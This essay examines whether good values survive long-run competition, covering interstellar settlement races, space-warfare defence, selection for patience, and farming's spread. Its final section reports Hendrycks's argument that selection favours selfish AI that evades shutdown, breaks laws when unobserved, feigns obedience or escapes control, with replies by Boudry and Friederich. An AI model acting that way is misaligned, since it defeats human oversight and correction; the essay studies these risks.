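In a comment on Shulman's post, Hanson agreed that an actor that began with a large share of the frontier could end with a large share of the unburned resources. It would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use a site only after the site had fallen too far behind the frontier to matter in the race. Hanson added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human that patient.

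Reliable alignment makes copying the winning strategy and waiting a good approach for the probes. It doesn't help with the people who send them, because they must still decide at the outset to put almost everything into expansion and then stick to that decision. Some values rule that out because their holders cannot wait or could not accept what they would have to do in the meantime.

Another commenter doubted that anyone would include the instructions, since happy lives in distant galaxies would not benefit the builders. Shulman answered that the first launches would take a huge mobilisation of resources, and that probes which only make more probes are not an exciting cause. Probes that eventually did something else could protect their senders from hostile settlers and report scientific discoveries. Within our galaxy, they could also send material home if the senders were willing to wait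 many millions of years. People who wanted any of these things would have a reason to fund probes that eventually stop racing, though the builders might prefer private paradises to good lives for strangers.

The same commenter also worried that a mutation in the probes' goals might produce a strain that spread slightly better and could take over the Eudaimonians' own frontier, and that the settlers might have to use everything they captured for attack and defence. Shulman replied to the second worry that interstellar distances are large, and that an owner who feared attack could use up a system's energy quickly instead of spreading it over trillions of years. Using it quickly would save something, but perhaps not much, because the owner would give up the enormous gain that Sandberg expects from waiting for the universe to cool.

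### Does selection favour the patient?

*Why might the future be good?* (Christiano, 2013) extends the same reasoning from space settlement to selection in general. Christiano's median expectation is that the future will be much more altruistic than the present, and he thinks the common picture of a slide towards cutthroat competition and vanishing empathy is essentially mistaken. He argues that anyone who cares about the future has reason to survive, gather resources and resist attack, whatever they want the future to be like. If one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of himself, the first will not start by making people happy while the second expands unchecked.

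History hasn't worked this way, and Christiano gives two reasons. The first is that animals rarely plan backwards from distant goals, so those with immediate drives to eat, mate and fight multiplied. Similarly, organisations that value expansion for its own sake tend to expand more readily than those that would have to justify it as a means to something else. The second is that people cannot copy their values faithfully. Children form their own, and a growing foundation must hire staff, whose views gradually pull it back towards those of the general population. AI systems that planned far ahead and passed on their goals intact would remove both obstacles.

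Christiano concludes that selection would then favour patience. Patient investors accumulate more wealth, as in Blume and Easley's theorems. People who care about later generations may have more children, and those who care about government a century from now will use their political influence to shape it instead of trying to win today's disputes. If selection works efficiently, the most influential values in a thousand years will be those of people who care today about what happens then.

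Whether that would be good depends on what patient people want. Christiano expects that once people's near-term interests drop out, their remaining values will resemble the moral views they already profess. He guesses that a bargain among everyone's long-term values would be perhaps 10 times worse than his own ideal, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He admits his evidence comes mostly from academics and intellectuals.

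A commenter asked how altruistic values would survive long enough for this to happen. Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, and that he hadn't addressed this. He thought it more likely than not that people would handle the problem, but wouldn't have put the chance as high as 90%. The commenter also suspected that the first planners with stable values might be too inefficient to survive against other designs. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future seems weak in the long run, unless it can first win some irreversible victory, such as killing everyone else. Because of that exception, altruists could lose everything within a decade even if they are more patient than their competitors.

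Patience is also compatible with terrible aims. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, points out that religious and political fanatics often care intensely about the distant future. He models the competition with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

dx/dt = x(f − f̄).

Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share grows whenever it spreads faster than average. If one group cares about the long run and shares Christiano's values, everyone else cares about the short run, and the first group always spreads faster, then the first group's share approaches 100%.

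Crawford then adds fanatics. The altruists start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, the fanatics start at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, and everyone else has a rate of 1. The altruists' share rises to just over 20% and then declines. They still spread at 1.5, but by then the fanatics have raised the average rate above that.

The fanatics win in this model because Crawford gave them the higher rate, and he agrees that no fanatical group is likely to keep such an advantage permanently. Altruistic ideas may have wider appeal in peaceful and prosperous times, and altruists may reason better and cooperate more easily. But fanatics recruit well in times of fear and have fewer scruples about seizing power. Crawford concludes that nobody has a principled way to predict which group will spread faster in the long run. His objection is compatible with Christiano's claim that selection doesn't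 disadvantage altruism as such, but it removes much of the reason to expect altruism to gain.

In *The Future of Darwinism* (2013), Brian Tomasik reaches a similar view for different reasons. He accepts that some altruists will remain competitive if they think strategically about the far future. But he expects selection to eliminate a good deal of today's altruism, because much of it comes from emotions that don't serve that strategy. He also doubts that caring about the next million years gives people much advantage over a corporation or wealthy family that plans shrewdly for the next few decades. Rich egoists will invest in advanced AI as readily as altruists will, and egoists who expect themselves or their children to live for billions of years will care about the distant future just as much.

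Tomasik therefore expects altruism to remain a minority value, with roughly the weight it has among powerful people today. This is partly because he distrusts arguments like Christiano's, since people can often make convincing theoretical arguments for opposite conclusions. His caution is reasonable, but the values of powerful people today are also an uncertain guide to a world where machines can follow a plan for a million years.

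### Can anyone hold what they have settled?

The plan to race first and spend later assumes that the race ends. If a neighbour can still seize a star after someone has settled it, the owner must keep up with the neighbour's weapons. Suppose the Locusts own as much as the Eudaimonians and devote all of it to attack. If attackers need twenty times the defenders' resources to win, the Eudaimonians can use 95% of their own for other things. If attackers need only twice as much, that share falls to half. If attackers need no more than defenders, the Eudaimonians have nothing left for other things and would have to live like the Locusts permanently.

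The plan therefore needs a defensive advantage, meaning that holding resources takes far less effort than seizing them. Beren Millidge makes the most detailed case for such an advantage in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), though he notes that he isn't a physicist and could easily be wrong about particular points. He imagines a war between two equally advanced civilisations, one controlling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away.

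The attackers' fastest weapons would be beams of light powered by whole stars. If enough of them converged on one spot, they could vaporise a planet in well under a second, without warning. But the attackers would be aiming with information 2.5 million years old, and the beams would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. If a space habitat changed its speed by one metre per second just after the attackers' last view of it, then by the time the beams arrived it could be about a thousand times as far from its expected position as the Earth is from the Sun. Sweeping all that space with beams would take an enormous amount of energy.

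Projectiles can correct their aim as they approach, but they travel more slowly than light. If one left Andromeda at 90% of the speed of light and the defenders saw the launch, they would have more than a quarter of a million years to prepare. Because space is so empty, they could make it miss by blinding its sensors or nudging it slightly off course, and either would take much less energy than the launch did.

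An invasion fleet would be in a worse position because it has to stop. It would need to carry fuel for braking, and its exhaust would point towards the defenders, who could see it approaching, perhaps for thousands of years. It would then face an established industry with supply lines millions of light-years shorter than its own. Millidge concludes that even a civilisation that wanted only to make paperclips would leave its neighbours alone, since conquest would use more material than it gained.

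Greater distances favour the defenders even more. Millidge thinks attacks between separate groups of galaxies would become infeasible at some point. Cosmic expansion will eventually put other galaxies out of reach, and the owner of an isolated group would then have no outside enemies. He expects most galaxies to belong to whoever settled them first, with perhaps short wars where several settlers arrived at about the same time.

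### What defence would cost

The defenders in this account survive partly by giving up the simplest way to use a star's energy, which is to surround it with collectors, called a Dyson sphere. Stars follow predictable paths and are hard to move, so an enemy could hit the sphere from millions of light-years away. Millidge advises a careful civilisation to treat anything near a star as expendable. It should extract the star's hydrogen and distribute it among billions of habitats that change course at random, each with enough fuel for billions of years.

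Moving and scattering everything would waste some energy and slow down any large mind whose parts had to exchange signals across wide gaps. The defenders could not stay concentrated until they detected a threat, because a beam attack comes without warning and the equipment for it looks much like ordinary equipment for transmitting power. They would have to accept these losses for as long as any enemy was in range. A civilisation that prized deep and rapid thought would lose more than one that valued ordinary happy lives, which might fit comfortably into scattered habitats.

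Distance would also give less protection against rivals from Earth, because they would all start in one solar system and spread through one galaxy. Millidge thinks defenders have only a small advantage at that scale. If the enemy were 100 light-years away, the habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second would be only about 6 million kilometres from its expected position when the beam arrived. The attackers would have to sweep an area about 600 million times smaller than in the war with Andromeda. So the Eudaimonians might be secure against distant galaxies and still face a long struggle with the Locusts in their own, unless one side had won or the two had made peace before they left the Solar System.

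The economic argument against attacking also assumes that attackers want to keep what they have. Millidge allows that an enemy driven by ideology might continue a bombardment indefinitely, no matter how many resources it used up. Carlsmith similarly worries that locusts might enjoy building weapons as an end in itself and so have no interest in ending an arms race.

Some weapons might destroy resources without capturing them. Physicists have speculated that empty space could be unstable, and that a disturbance might tip it into a lower-energy state. This change, called vacuum decay, would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Attackers might also find ways to make stars explode or collapse into black holes. Moving randomly would not protect anyone from vacuum decay, and a small group that could start it could threaten everyone, even if its victims needed few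 resources to hold their territory against an ordinary invasion.

In the discussion after Carlsmith's talk on whether goodness can compete, one commenter put the chance that defence has the advantage at perhaps 80%, and so estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. The commenter also put the chance that something like vacuum decay can be triggered at around 40%, but gave no calculation for either estimate. The main argument for defence was that things in space are far apart and reaching them quickly takes a lot of resources, though the commenter acknowledged that the most efficient structures might be too slow to dodge attacks.

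The 20% figure seems to be based on the assumption that locusts take everything if defence fails and nothing if it holds. But even when defence holds, locusts keep whatever they settled first. The expected loss is therefore about 21% if they begin with 1% of the resources, and 60% if they begin with half, as in Shulman's example. The commenter wanted serious precautions wherever a defensive advantage was absent or still uncertain. On these figures, the most valuable precaution would be to keep locusts from getting a large share at the start.

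## Which values carry a cost that copying cannot remove?

An actor can copy a rival's methods without sacrificing any of her values if everything she cares about can wait until the contest is over. She can build happy cities afterward, but she can't postpone keeping a promise or thinking before an irreversible step. In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith lists several values that might put their holders at a disadvantage even if they plan as well as anyone else. These values could decide the outcome by slowing growth for as long as it continues, so that even a small burden compounds, or by ruling out a single move that would settle who controls what.

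### What locusts gain by burning more

Carlsmith's clearest example is locusts that would burn a galaxy for a 1% gain in speed. He worries most about superintelligent locusts, because actors with good values would have no advantage in intelligence over them.

The disadvantage depends on how fast a galaxy's resources could send probes. Sandberg calculates that once γ reaches about 100 million, faint radiation left over from the Big Bang would start creating new particles when it struck a probe, and would slow the probe noticeably. Such a probe would be slower than light by about one part in 20 quadrillion. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, counts about 20 billion galaxies that we could still affect. With perfect rockets, sending 500 tonnes to each of them at that speed would use the mass of about 100 suns, or roughly a billionth of a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. With fusion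 rockets for braking, sending the same payloads at 99.9% of the speed of light would use the mass of about eight suns.

Real probes would probably not survive at the higher speed, but the calculation shows that burning more resources would stop giving a locust useful extra speed long before it had burned the whole galaxy. Burning more could still help if it produced extra probes or warships. That advantage would last until every site had an owner, or longer if owners couldn't defend their sites without using many resources.

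### Limits on means

Carlsmith also considers rivals who are willing to lie, cheat and steal. An owner who refuses to do so has fewer options, but she may gain partners who would never trust a known cheat. Her refusal is only a small disadvantage if the same actors expect to deal with one another for a long time and can find out who cheated. The disadvantage is greatest when a single betrayal would decide the whole contest, such as a surprise attack that leaves no one able to retaliate. It would last as long as such opportunities existed, and greater wealth wouldn't make an absolute rule any easier to break.

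Other strategies might cause suffering, exploitation or tyranny without breaking any particular rule. Carlsmith notes that liberal economies and governments have competed well for about a century, but he considers this a very small sample of possible political strategies. Crueller strategies that nobody has tried might compete better.

The disadvantage depends on whether an owner treats suffering as something to minimise or something she must never cause. Suppose two equally wealthy owners both use workers who suffer, since using such workers makes their economies grow fastest. If the number of workers grows in proportion to wealth, half of all the suffering happens during the last doubling, and about seven-eighths during the last three doublings.

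One of the owners could therefore copy the cruel method and abandon it before growth ends. If contented workers would lower her growth rate by a tenth, and she switched to them for the last three doublings, she would finish with about 45% of the combined wealth instead of half. She would avoid about seven-eighths of the suffering on her side. But she would need to know when growth would end, because if she kept expecting more doublings, she might never switch.

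An owner who refused to cause any of that suffering would have to use contented workers from the start. By the time her rival's wealth had grown a millionfold, she would hold only a fifth of their combined wealth. Her stricter moral view would put her at a much greater disadvantage, even though both owners dislike the same suffering.

### People to protect and successors to check

Protecting biological humans could also be a disadvantage, because they are fragile. But housing and feeding a fixed number of people would take a negligible share of a growing fortune. Ord expects travel between galaxies to be particularly difficult for biological humans, so an owner who insisted on sending people with the first probes might fall behind. The owner could avoid this delay by sending machines ahead.

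An owner could lose far more to threats, because a rival can demand whatever she would give up to save her people. If she owned a thousand stars and would give up a hundred to save everyone on Earth, she could lose a tenth of her wealth to one credible threat. She would remain exposed as long as her people lived within a rival's reach. At first, most owners would share this weakness, since they would be human or care about people who were. The weakness would put good values at a particular disadvantage only if some owners stopped caring about anyone with a biological body.

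Carlsmith also lists the expense of preventing value drift, an expense that careless owners avoid. It need not grow with an owner's wealth, because she needs to test each new design of mind only once, no matter how many copies she makes. Testing might therefore take a shrinking fraction of her wealth as she gets richer.

The time needed for testing is harder to reduce. If rivals introduced a better design every month and her tests took three months, her designs would always be three months out of date. Distance would also make supervision harder. According to Ord, neighbouring groups of galaxies could exchange hundreds of messages and replies before cosmic expansion separated them permanently. That might be enough to agree on broad aims, but not to supervise every change.

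### Unequal ease of persuasion

Some values may also be easier to argue for than others. An owner who is persuaded to change her values keeps all her resources but uses them for something else. Her aligned AI systems would then serve her new aims.

Christiano's *Decoupling deliberation from competition* explains why it is hard to protect people from manipulation without isolating them. Suppose Alice and Bob are trying to work out what they want. They can learn from each other's experiences and arguments, but the same conversations let Bob mislead Alice or exploit her fears. Each also has a reason to become smarter quickly, to manipulate the other or to resist manipulation. They could think alone for a long time, but they would lose the benefits of talking and might not trust each other when they met again.

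Nobody knows how large this effect would be, or which values it would favour. Good values might win more converts if people found them attractive after careful thought, while simple or frightening messages might do better when people were in a hurry. The effect would last as long as owners remained open to persuasion. An owner could end it for herself by fixing her values permanently, but she could not then correct her mistakes.

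### Reflection with and without rivals

Less reflective actors may have an advantage even if they make mistakes by their own standards. Carlsmith gives the example of an actor who doesn't stop to think before adopting a strategy that involves a great deal of suffering. She would have rejected the strategy if she had thought about it, but a rival who took the time to think might have lost in the meantime.

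Shulman's waiting strategy lets an owner postpone many questions, including what to do with a galaxy once her probes arrive. But before she acts, she must decide which methods she will allow, which AI systems she will trust with power, and whether her probes need safeguards that nobody could add after launch. Greenblatt worried that a race to launch could make it harder to take precautions everywhere against vacuum decay and locusts.

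An actor with no rivals loses very little by waiting. Ord estimates that cosmic expansion puts about three galaxies a year permanently out of reach, reducing the volume we can affect by about one part in 5 billion. Waiting a thousand years would lose about 3,000 of the 20 billion galaxies now within reach. Waiting a million years would lose about one part in 5,000, and waiting 50 million years would lose 1%. These figures assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts.

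A small improvement in the final decision could justify a very long delay. Suppose a civilisation has a 50% chance of using the galaxies well, and using them badly would be worth nothing. If more thought raised the chance to 51%, the expected value would rise by 2%. By Ord's figures, a delay of about 100 million years would cancel that gain.

A comment on the post *To reduce astronomical waste* points out that this reasoning works only for someone who is alone or can speak for everyone. If one group waits, others with different values may launch first and settle the space around it. Even if the waiting group later developed faster probes, it would have lost the nearest sites.

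The loss depends on where the rival starts. Suppose two civilisations send probes in every direction at the same speed, each keeps whatever it reaches first, and one starts later. The late civilisation's share of very distant galaxies is

(1 − vd/D) / 2,

where d is the delay in years, D is the distance between the starting points in light-years, and v is the probes' speed as a fraction of the speed of light. The formula holds while vd is less than D. If the delay is any longer, the late civilisation gets nothing beyond what it already occupies. The table uses probes that travel at almost the speed of light.

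| Delay | Loss with no rival | Share left, rival starts 10 light-years away | Share left, rival starts 100,000 light-years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion | 45% | 50% |
| 5 years | 1 part in 1 billion | 25% | 50% |
| 1,000 years | 1 part in 5 million | Nothing | 49.5% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | Nothing | Nothing |

Pausing for a thousand years to think would do almost no harm if the nearest rival were on the other side of the galaxy, but it would be ruinous if the rival were around a neighbouring star. Rivals from Earth would be even closer. Neptune is only about four light-hours from the Sun, so a day's delay could be decisive between two equally fast groups from our solar system.

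Competition might still leave some time for reflection. Sandberg notes that groups may benefit from delaying their launches while technology is improving, and if they all waited, they could reflect in the meantime without falling behind. But a poorer group would expect to lose the race that followed, so it might prefer to launch early and in secret.

### When a head start matters most

The most important delays might happen before anyone could launch a probe to another star. One account divides competition for the long-term future into three stages, based on what one actor could control. In the first, an actor might gain control of Earth through the most powerful AI or self-replicating machines. The second is the contest for the Sun's energy, and the third is the race for the galaxy.

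Its author guesses that the first stage might settle about 70% of the long-term future, the second about 30%, and the third almost nothing. These are personal estimates, but they fit the account's model of solar collectors, in which catching up takes 80 times the leader's investment after four years and about 150 times after five.

Rivals might not notice in time. The author thinks someone could disguise the early work as asteroid mining, though probably not for long, and puts the chance of success at only about 20%. The leader could also place its collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's.

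Readers of the account argued that the same growth could decide the contest on Earth first. They said a one-year lead might be decisive if one group could build self-replicating industry there, and that nobody else with the technology would willingly wait that long. The author replied that a weaker power on Earth might still overtake the leader by moving into space early. Both sides expect a head start to matter most when growth is fastest.

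How much an actor loses by pausing depends on how many doublings it misses. Suppose two owners have equal wealth, and one's wealth stops growing for a year while the other's keeps growing with the economy. If the economy grows by 3% a year, the owner who paused still has about 49% of their combined wealth. If the economy doubles every month, she has about 0.02%. A head start would also matter in the third stage, but on this account it is unlikely that several groups would get that far.

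An owner can think about her ultimate aims while her AI systems keep building. She suffers the full disadvantage of a pause only if she has to decide whether to build at all. For example, she might want to know whether a new system would be conscious before creating a billion copies of it, or she might need to decide whether to put a powerful AI system in charge of her defences. These questions are likely to arise in the first two stages, when a year's delay sets her back the most.

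### Could AI advice make reflection fast enough?

Christiano hopes that aligned AI could make deliberation largely independent of competition. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, would have AI systems that earned money, fought wars and kept them safe while they worked out what they wanted. Eventually the systems would need so little help from them that they could stop thinking about competition. If the systems protected them well enough, the rivalry would have little effect on their conclusions. This could remove most of the competitive disadvantage of reflecting on ultimate aims, though it wouldn't settle what the systems may do in the meantime.

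AI advisers could also answer urgent questions faster than people can. An adviser that thought a thousand times faster than a person could work through a century of arguments in about five weeks. In an economy that doubled every month, pausing for those five weeks would still reduce an owner's share from half to about 30%. An adviser a million times faster would need less than an hour, and the delay would hardly matter. But a rival might use equally fast systems to speed up its growth, so the owner could still miss several doublings while waiting.

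The owner would also have to decide whether to believe the answer. She could check the reasoning herself, but then she could decide only as fast as she could read. If she accepted the answer without checking, she would be relying on a prediction of what she would have concluded. Even a perfectly loyal adviser could get this prediction wrong, because her values might depend on experiences and conversations she hadn't yet had. Under competitive pressure, she might hand over such decisions before she had good reason to trust the adviser's judgement more than her own.

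Christiano argues that the kinds of moral change we know and trust are slow. People think and talk together, gradually refine their norms and bring up new generations. He wants humans to have time to continue this process even if technology could make them much smarter almost immediately. He expects people eventually to let AI systems work out what humans would want, but only once everyone is ready, many years after it first becomes possible. A rushed process might reach a conclusion that nobody had come to accept, or leave out people who needed longer to understand the arguments or explain their objections.

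Slow deliberation has drawbacks even when it is sheltered from competition. Alice and Bob might prefer to promise each other fair treatment while neither knows who will become more powerful. If they talk slowly and competition continues, one may become more powerful before they agree and then have less reason to make the promise. If they hurry, they may accept terms they would have rejected after more thought.

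The three-stage account gives humanity a roughly 10% to 30% chance of solving the hard moral questions. In most of the cases where humanity succeeds, aligned superintelligence completes the necessary reflection quickly. On that view, AI advice is the best hope for reflection, but it is far from guaranteed to work.

Careful thought might also go badly wrong without competition to correct it. Christiano admits that competition usefully checks communities whose habits lead them to false beliefs or absurd aims. In the discussion of his essay, he distinguished the view that a few groups would make serious mistakes from the more pessimistic view that almost everyone would. He saw little evidence that permanent decline would be widespread. But if the pessimists are right, giving everyone unlimited time to think would not reliably produce good decisions.

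AI advice could make reflection much faster, but it would completely remove the disadvantage of reflecting only if an owner could trust an answer almost as soon as she received it. Reliable alignment would make that more plausible because she wouldn't have to worry that the adviser was deceiving her for its own ends, though she could still have asked the wrong question.

### Who chooses the rival?

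An audience member at Carlsmith's talk objected that many of these disadvantages could also apply to actors with bad values. A cruel ruler might refuse to break religious vows, a fanatic might need to protect a sacred city, and a selfish billionaire might spend years deciding what to do with his fortune. The effect depends on which value systems will be competing, which nobody knows.

Carlsmith largely accepted the point. He called his argument "a little cheat-sy", because he could choose the rival from every possible value system. With that much choice, it would be surprising if no rival had an advantage over good values. But few people today want to burn a galaxy just to reach the next one sooner. Real competition may never produce the worst rival, which he saw as a reason for hope.

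He also doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale. One may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. The winner can also depend on the setting, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses on land. Good values could therefore be a disadvantage against one rival and still survive because that rival loses to someone else.

Another questioner said there are no complete locusts today, and that the first ones would probably be only partly locust-like. Carlsmith replied that there would still be a gradual pull towards valuing power for its own sake. Owners who have come to enjoy expansion don't have to justify each step, so they may move slightly faster. If competition rewards each small change like this, it could produce something close to a locust without anyone choosing that outcome. He noted that the philosopher Nick Land already sees capitalism as heading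 towards the pursuit of power for its own sake.

This reply depends on two conditions. First, the owners' values must be able to change, or new owners with different values must keep appearing. Second, each step towards valuing power for itself must bring some advantage over a patient owner who values it only as a means. That advantage might disappear long before anyone became a complete locust. For instance, if burning a billionth of a galaxy provides all the useful speed, someone willing to burn the rest gains no further advantage in speed.

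The objection that the rivals are hand-picked is therefore strongest for the most extreme locusts. It is weaker for moral limits and reflection, because there are already people who lie, accept cruel methods or act before thinking. Carlsmith similarly said that the worry about moral limits doesn't depend much on a rival's exact values. An ordinary ambitious owner in a hurry could be enough to put those who reflect carefully at a disadvantage.

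## What evidence is there that competition overrides what people choose?

Assadi's main historical example of competition overriding choice is the spread of farming. A given area of land can feed more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farming groups grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died out or took up farming themselves. Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen this, because early farmers were worse fed and had more disease. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

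The example works only if farmers displaced foragers, rather than foragers taking up farming because they preferred it, and if farmers' lives were worse in ways that people at the time would have cared about. The evidence for displacement is stronger than the evidence about how well people lived.

### How farming spread

Genetic evidence helps show whether farmers displaced foragers or foragers copied them, because foragers who learned to farm would have passed on their own ancestry. Farming reached Europe from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, analysed the ancestry of 618 Europeans who lived between about 8,500 and 5,000 years ago. Anatolian ancestry became predominant across Europe, though its share fell with distance from where farming began.

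The researchers then simulated people who moved around, had children, competed for food and sometimes learned to farm from their neighbours. The simulation matched the ancient genomes best when learning was very rare, with only about one farmer in a thousand at the edge of the farmed area converting a forager each year. Farming advanced by roughly a kilometre a year, and learning accounted for only about 0.5% of that speed. If learning had been more than about three times as common, farmers' ancestry would have been in the minority across most of the simulated area.

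This is strong evidence that most European foragers did not simply copy their farming neighbours, but it doesn't explain why. They may have disliked farming, or farmers may have kept them off the best land. Farming also began as a local choice in Anatolia, where foragers took it up themselves before their descendants carried it into Europe.

Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, modelled the contest between the two populations. In their model, the number of foragers, H, changes at the rate

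dH/dt = gH(1 − H/K) − mHF.

Here F is the number of farmers, K is the number of foragers the land can support, and g is the rate at which foragers would multiply if they had plenty of room. The last term is the loss farmers cause, and m measures its severity. This loss could come from violence, disease, damage to hunting grounds or foragers leaving the region. If mF stays above g, the foragers decline towards zero. The result depends on how many farmers there are, not on whether they are healthy or content.

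The researchers fitted the model to radiocarbon dates from three regions. The table shows the average times in the simulations that best matched the dates.

| Region | Until farmers outnumber foragers | Until foragers disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 175 years | 341 years |
| Kyushu, Japan | 417 years | 523 years |
| Denmark | 458 years | 735 years |

These estimates are rough because they come from only 229 dates. In more than half of the Danish simulations, a noticeable population of foragers remained at the end of the period studied. To save computing time, the researchers fitted only outcomes in which farmers survive in the long run, so the results suggest how quickly foragers lost but not whether they had to. In southern Scandinavia, the boundary between farmers and foragers hardly moved for over a thousand years from about 5200 BC, and farming then spread rapidly after about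 4000 BC.

### Were the farmers worse off?

Most of the evidence about early farmers' health comes from skeletons. Children who are hungry or often ill tend to become shorter adults. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declining height in 14 analyses, covering populations in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes such declines to a greater risk of famine, a narrower range of nutrients, and more infection in permanent settlements. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) studied 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found that growth suffered after farming arrived and took about 6,000 years to recover.

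But height is an imperfect guide to health. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* found that European foragers had genes for greater height, so Europeans would have become shorter when farmers replaced them even if nobody's diet had changed. Early European farmers were still shorter than their genes would predict, which suggests that poor food or disease also reduced their height. In some other regions, people stayed the same height or grew taller, and *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that differences in diet and infectious disease were also less distinct in many places than older studies suggested.

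Keeping livestock probably made people sicker, but much of the harm may have come long after the first farmers had displaced their neighbours. *The spatiotemporal distribution of human pathogens in ancient Eurasia* searched for traces of microbes in the remains of 1,313 people. The earliest traces it found of diseases that spread from animals are about 6,500 years old, and the traces peak about 5,000 years ago. Farming had reached Iberia roughly a thousand years before the first of them.

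Farmers could have multiplied despite worse health. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes a theory in which a starchy diet and settled life first led women to have more children, so populations grew by 1% to 2% a year until deaths caught up with births. Even at 1% a year, a population grows about 20-fold in three centuries, which would have given farmers a large advantage in numbers before growth stopped.

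A similar trade-off exists today among the Agta, a people in the Philippines who traditionally live by foraging. Those who settle down have more infections and lose more of their children, but they have so many more births that more of their children survive overall. In *Engagement in agricultural work is associated with reduced leisure time*, Dyble, Thorley and colleagues found that Agta who do more farm work have less leisure. Other peoples may respond differently, because fertility depends heavily on culture and local conditions.

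The spread of farming is therefore a plausible example of competition favouring a practice that increased the population while making many people's lives worse. It is less clear that competition overrode what people wanted. Some parents may have been willing to work harder and eat worse to have a larger family, and we cannot know what the foragers would have chosen for their descendants.

Farming also differs from the plan of racing first and enjoying the gains later. Foragers who copied the farmers could keep their land and their families, but they couldn't return to foraging once they were safe, because land that feeds many farmers cannot feed as many foragers. They would also have had to keep farming for as long as their neighbours did. By contrast, a group that settles a distant galaxy may eventually have no neighbours to fear.

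### Out of reach of competitors

The foragers of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, escaped this pressure for a long time. Assadi suggests that the sea gave them a defensive advantage, because farmers had no ships that could reach them. The foragers didn't have to match the farmers' numbers or agree on rules with them.

The islands' foragers lost their protection when ships improved. According to *Alcohol consumption, life history and extinction risk among Raute hunter–gatherers from Nepal*, pressure from outsiders wiped out most of the forager groups there. India now forbids visits to the island where the most isolated group still lives, so that group survives partly because a much stronger power chooses to leave it alone. The case supports the claim that a strong enough defensive advantage can preserve an uncompetitive way of life, but it also shows that other people's advances can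 remove that advantage.

Many people today seem to have similar freedom without living on remote islands. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and more of it might make their economies more competitive. Religions and political constitutions can also last for centuries without being the most competitive arrangements.

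Assadi argues that this freedom may be temporary, because limits to growth could bring back subsistence living and slower technological change would give selection time to take full effect. The spread of farming supports the second point, since farmers had centuries to replace foragers in each region and kept their advantage throughout. Few modern weapons or business practices keep an advantage for nearly that long. But neither reason shows that the freedom will end, because people might limit their numbers or secure their property before growth and invention slow down.

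### Would competition breed selfish AI?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will act on AI systems. Selection requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet these conditions because there are many different systems, developers build new ones from old ones, and users adopt some more widely than others. Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish systems, meaning ones whose behaviour helps them spread at people's expense, whether or not anyone intended it.

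In his account, companies and governments will adopt whatever systems best help them beat their rivals. A system that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught, so the second will often do better. Systems that are hard to switch off will tend to stay in use. New generations of AI could also appear within minutes, so changes that take thousands of years in animals might happen very quickly.

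The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection produces selfish creatures mainly when nobody directs it. Dogs also meet Hendrycks's three conditions, but breeders control which dogs reproduce and have made many breeds obedient and gentle by refusing to breed from aggressive animals. AI remains domesticated in the same sense as long as people decide which systems to copy, release or retire, even if AI does much of the work of designing new ones.

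They add that AI development differs from biological evolution in two other ways that make it easier for people to steer. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so improvements don't pass only from parent to offspring. Engineers can also redesign a system completely instead of waiting for small random changes to add up.

Market competition doesn't necessarily override what people choose. Airlines compete intensely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers want safety, regulators demand it, and an airline that neglects it may not survive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

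Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has so many uses and engineers understand its inner workings poorly. But they note that farmers bred plants and animals successfully for thousands of years without knowing about genes, though some of their experiments went wrong. A selfish AI system might also pretend to be obedient so that people would keep it, but Boudry and Friederich answer that this objection assumes the system is already selfish, when the question is how selection would make it so. They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems escaped human control, copied themselves and competed for resources, selection could make them selfish and very dangerous.

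Domestication is a good reason to think that AI could serve its owners, but a much weaker reason to think that those owners will want good things. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Some breeders choose dogs for their aggression, and an army might choose the AI systems that are best at killing. If AI is reliably aligned, the selfish systems Hendrycks describes never arise, and selection acts on the owners instead. An owner who wants her systems to obey the law might still fall behind a competitor who only requires that his don't get caught. She might then loosen her rules, just as a breeder who prefers gentle dogs might buy fierce ones when his neighbours do.

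Aviation's safety record is also less reassuring in a multipolar world. Passengers, courts and regulators can all punish a careless airline. Powerful states may have trading partners and allies to please, but no authority can enforce rules on all of them. Competition between them would preserve a moral limit only where a state lost more than it gained by breaking it.

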